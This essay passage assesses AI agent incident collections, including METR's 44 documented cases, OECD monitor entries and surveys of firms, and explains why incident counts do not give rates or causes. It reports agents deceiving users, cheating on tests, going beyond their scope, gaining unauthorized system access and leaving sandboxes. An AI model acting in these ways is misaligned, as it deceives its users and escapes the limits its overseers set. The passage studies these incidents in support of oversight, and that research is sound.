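METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers more serious behaviour, listing 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. It found elements of both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

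The cases came from three sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards | 24 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, a language model searched company documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 44 incidents, which may have more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

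This selection is reasonable for showing what agents have already done. But METR included only deliberate acts, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave on purpose and how often they misunderstand. It is also hard to establish what an agent "knowingly" did, as Anthropic discovered after taking Claude's statements about a simulation at face value. The severity tiers don't identify causes either, because they depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the incidents more finely within each tier, and seven of them involved Claude Opus 4.7 itself.

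### When a label hardens too early

The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories. Its entry of 1 September 2026, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributes the Claude incidents to "misconfigured test environments". Eight days later, Anthropic published its revised diagnosis, which added biased reasoning and recklessness as causes.

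The entry repeated the best explanation then available, and the misconfiguration remains the immediate cause. The wording quoted here dates from 2 September, so it doesn't show whether the OECD corrected the entry after the revision. A researcher who counted causes from that version would have recorded a fault in the environment and nothing about the model.

The monitor's own entries gave conflicting explanations. On 10 August, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* attributed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a misconfigured environment. On the same day, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* said that models in overlapping events had "autonomously escaped". The summaries are labelled as AI-generated, and each probably follows the emphasis of the news stories behind it. "Escaped" is misleading for the Claude incidents because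 Anthropic had left the connection open.

Agreement between coders doesn't protect against this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers coded ten incidents using only the reports in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was low, with a kappa of 0.31 on a version that gives credit for near misses. Language models, which do the tracker's routine coding, matched the reviewers' agreed answers on cause fairly well, but the causal codes covered little more than when in the system's life the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. Two careful coders who had read only Anthropic's July account would probably both have chosen misconfiguration.

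A better entry would allow several causes and give the date and evidence for each, for instance "misconfiguration, according to Anthropic in July, based partly on the models' written reasoning", so that later readers would know which part to check. The AI Incident Database at least warns that its editors may revise incident titles as they review older records.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of incidents in a collection depends on much more than how often agents misbehave:

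incidents collected = uses × rate per use × chance that someone notices × chance that it reaches the collection.

Calculating a rate requires the number of uses, which incident databases rarely have. The last two terms also differ between causes, because journalists are more likely to write about an agent that attacks a stranger than about one that misreads a date. The invented figures below show how much this can distort the counts.

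| Cause | Actual incidents | Share that reach the database | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Model ignored a clear limit | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Ignored limits account for 10% of actual incidents but 69% of those in the database. Collecting more reports in the same way would make the 69% figure more precise but no closer to 10%.

Duplicates also distort the totals. The OECD monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026, and the Claude incidents appear in several of its entries, including *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* from July. The OECD also notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the trend depends on whether one measures total coverage or share of coverage. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers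 between May and July 2026, some of them for older events, so a rise in new entries could reflect more work by its editors rather than more incidents involving agents.

Incident counts can rise over a few months because people discuss incidents more or use agents more. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a review of more than 180,000 transcripts found 698 incidents related to scheming, and credible cases rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. Online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold over the same period. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves growth of about 2.9-fold, so extra discussion probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But OpenClaw launched during those months, and if the use of agents tripled, the number of incidents per use may not have risen.

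### What a firm means by "gone rogue"

Surveys ask firms directly, so they don't depend on which incidents reach the news. Cawley (2026) reports one in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, an article for the technology site TechRadar. TechRadar tagged the article with the name of Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, so a company with a commercial interest may be behind the figure.

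Even a perfectly neutral survey would say little about how agents behave per task. If an agent goes wrong in one task out of 1,000, the chance that a firm sees at least one failure in 700 tasks is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

"Over half of firms" is therefore compatible with agents that work properly 99.9% of the time, and also with much worse ones.

The survey is even less informative about causes. A manager whose agent sent the refund email could truthfully answer yes if the clerk's request was ambiguous, if the permission check was missing or if the agent had copied a colleague's notes. To learn anything about causes, researchers would have to ask what the agent's instructions were, what it had permission to do and whether anyone had reproduced the behaviour, and many managers wouldn't know the answers.

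Researchers also disagree about the phrase "going rogue". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Mitchell objects that it obscures the human decisions behind the hacking incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group Apollo Research, emphasises that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He thinks similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix and not specific to one company. The similarity would be stronger evidence if the cases were independent, but the same contractor, Irregular, managed the tests at three of the companies, according to the OECD's misconfiguration entry.

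In *'Going rogue'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". But nobody had told the models to attack real companies, and Seth's description, which dates from early August, before Anthropic's revision, now looks as premature as the OECD's.

### Investigating the worst cases

A collection is more useful for choosing which incidents to investigate than for explaining them. In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The researchers would establish which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also look for training runs that had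 reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the planned fix addressed the cause.

To find the cause of an incident, investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain a model without part of its data and see what changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

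The first attempt, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was much shorter. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, mostly the week from 7 to 13 July. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, outsiders could examine the incident only with OpenAI's consent. They argue that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such cases, and they want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.
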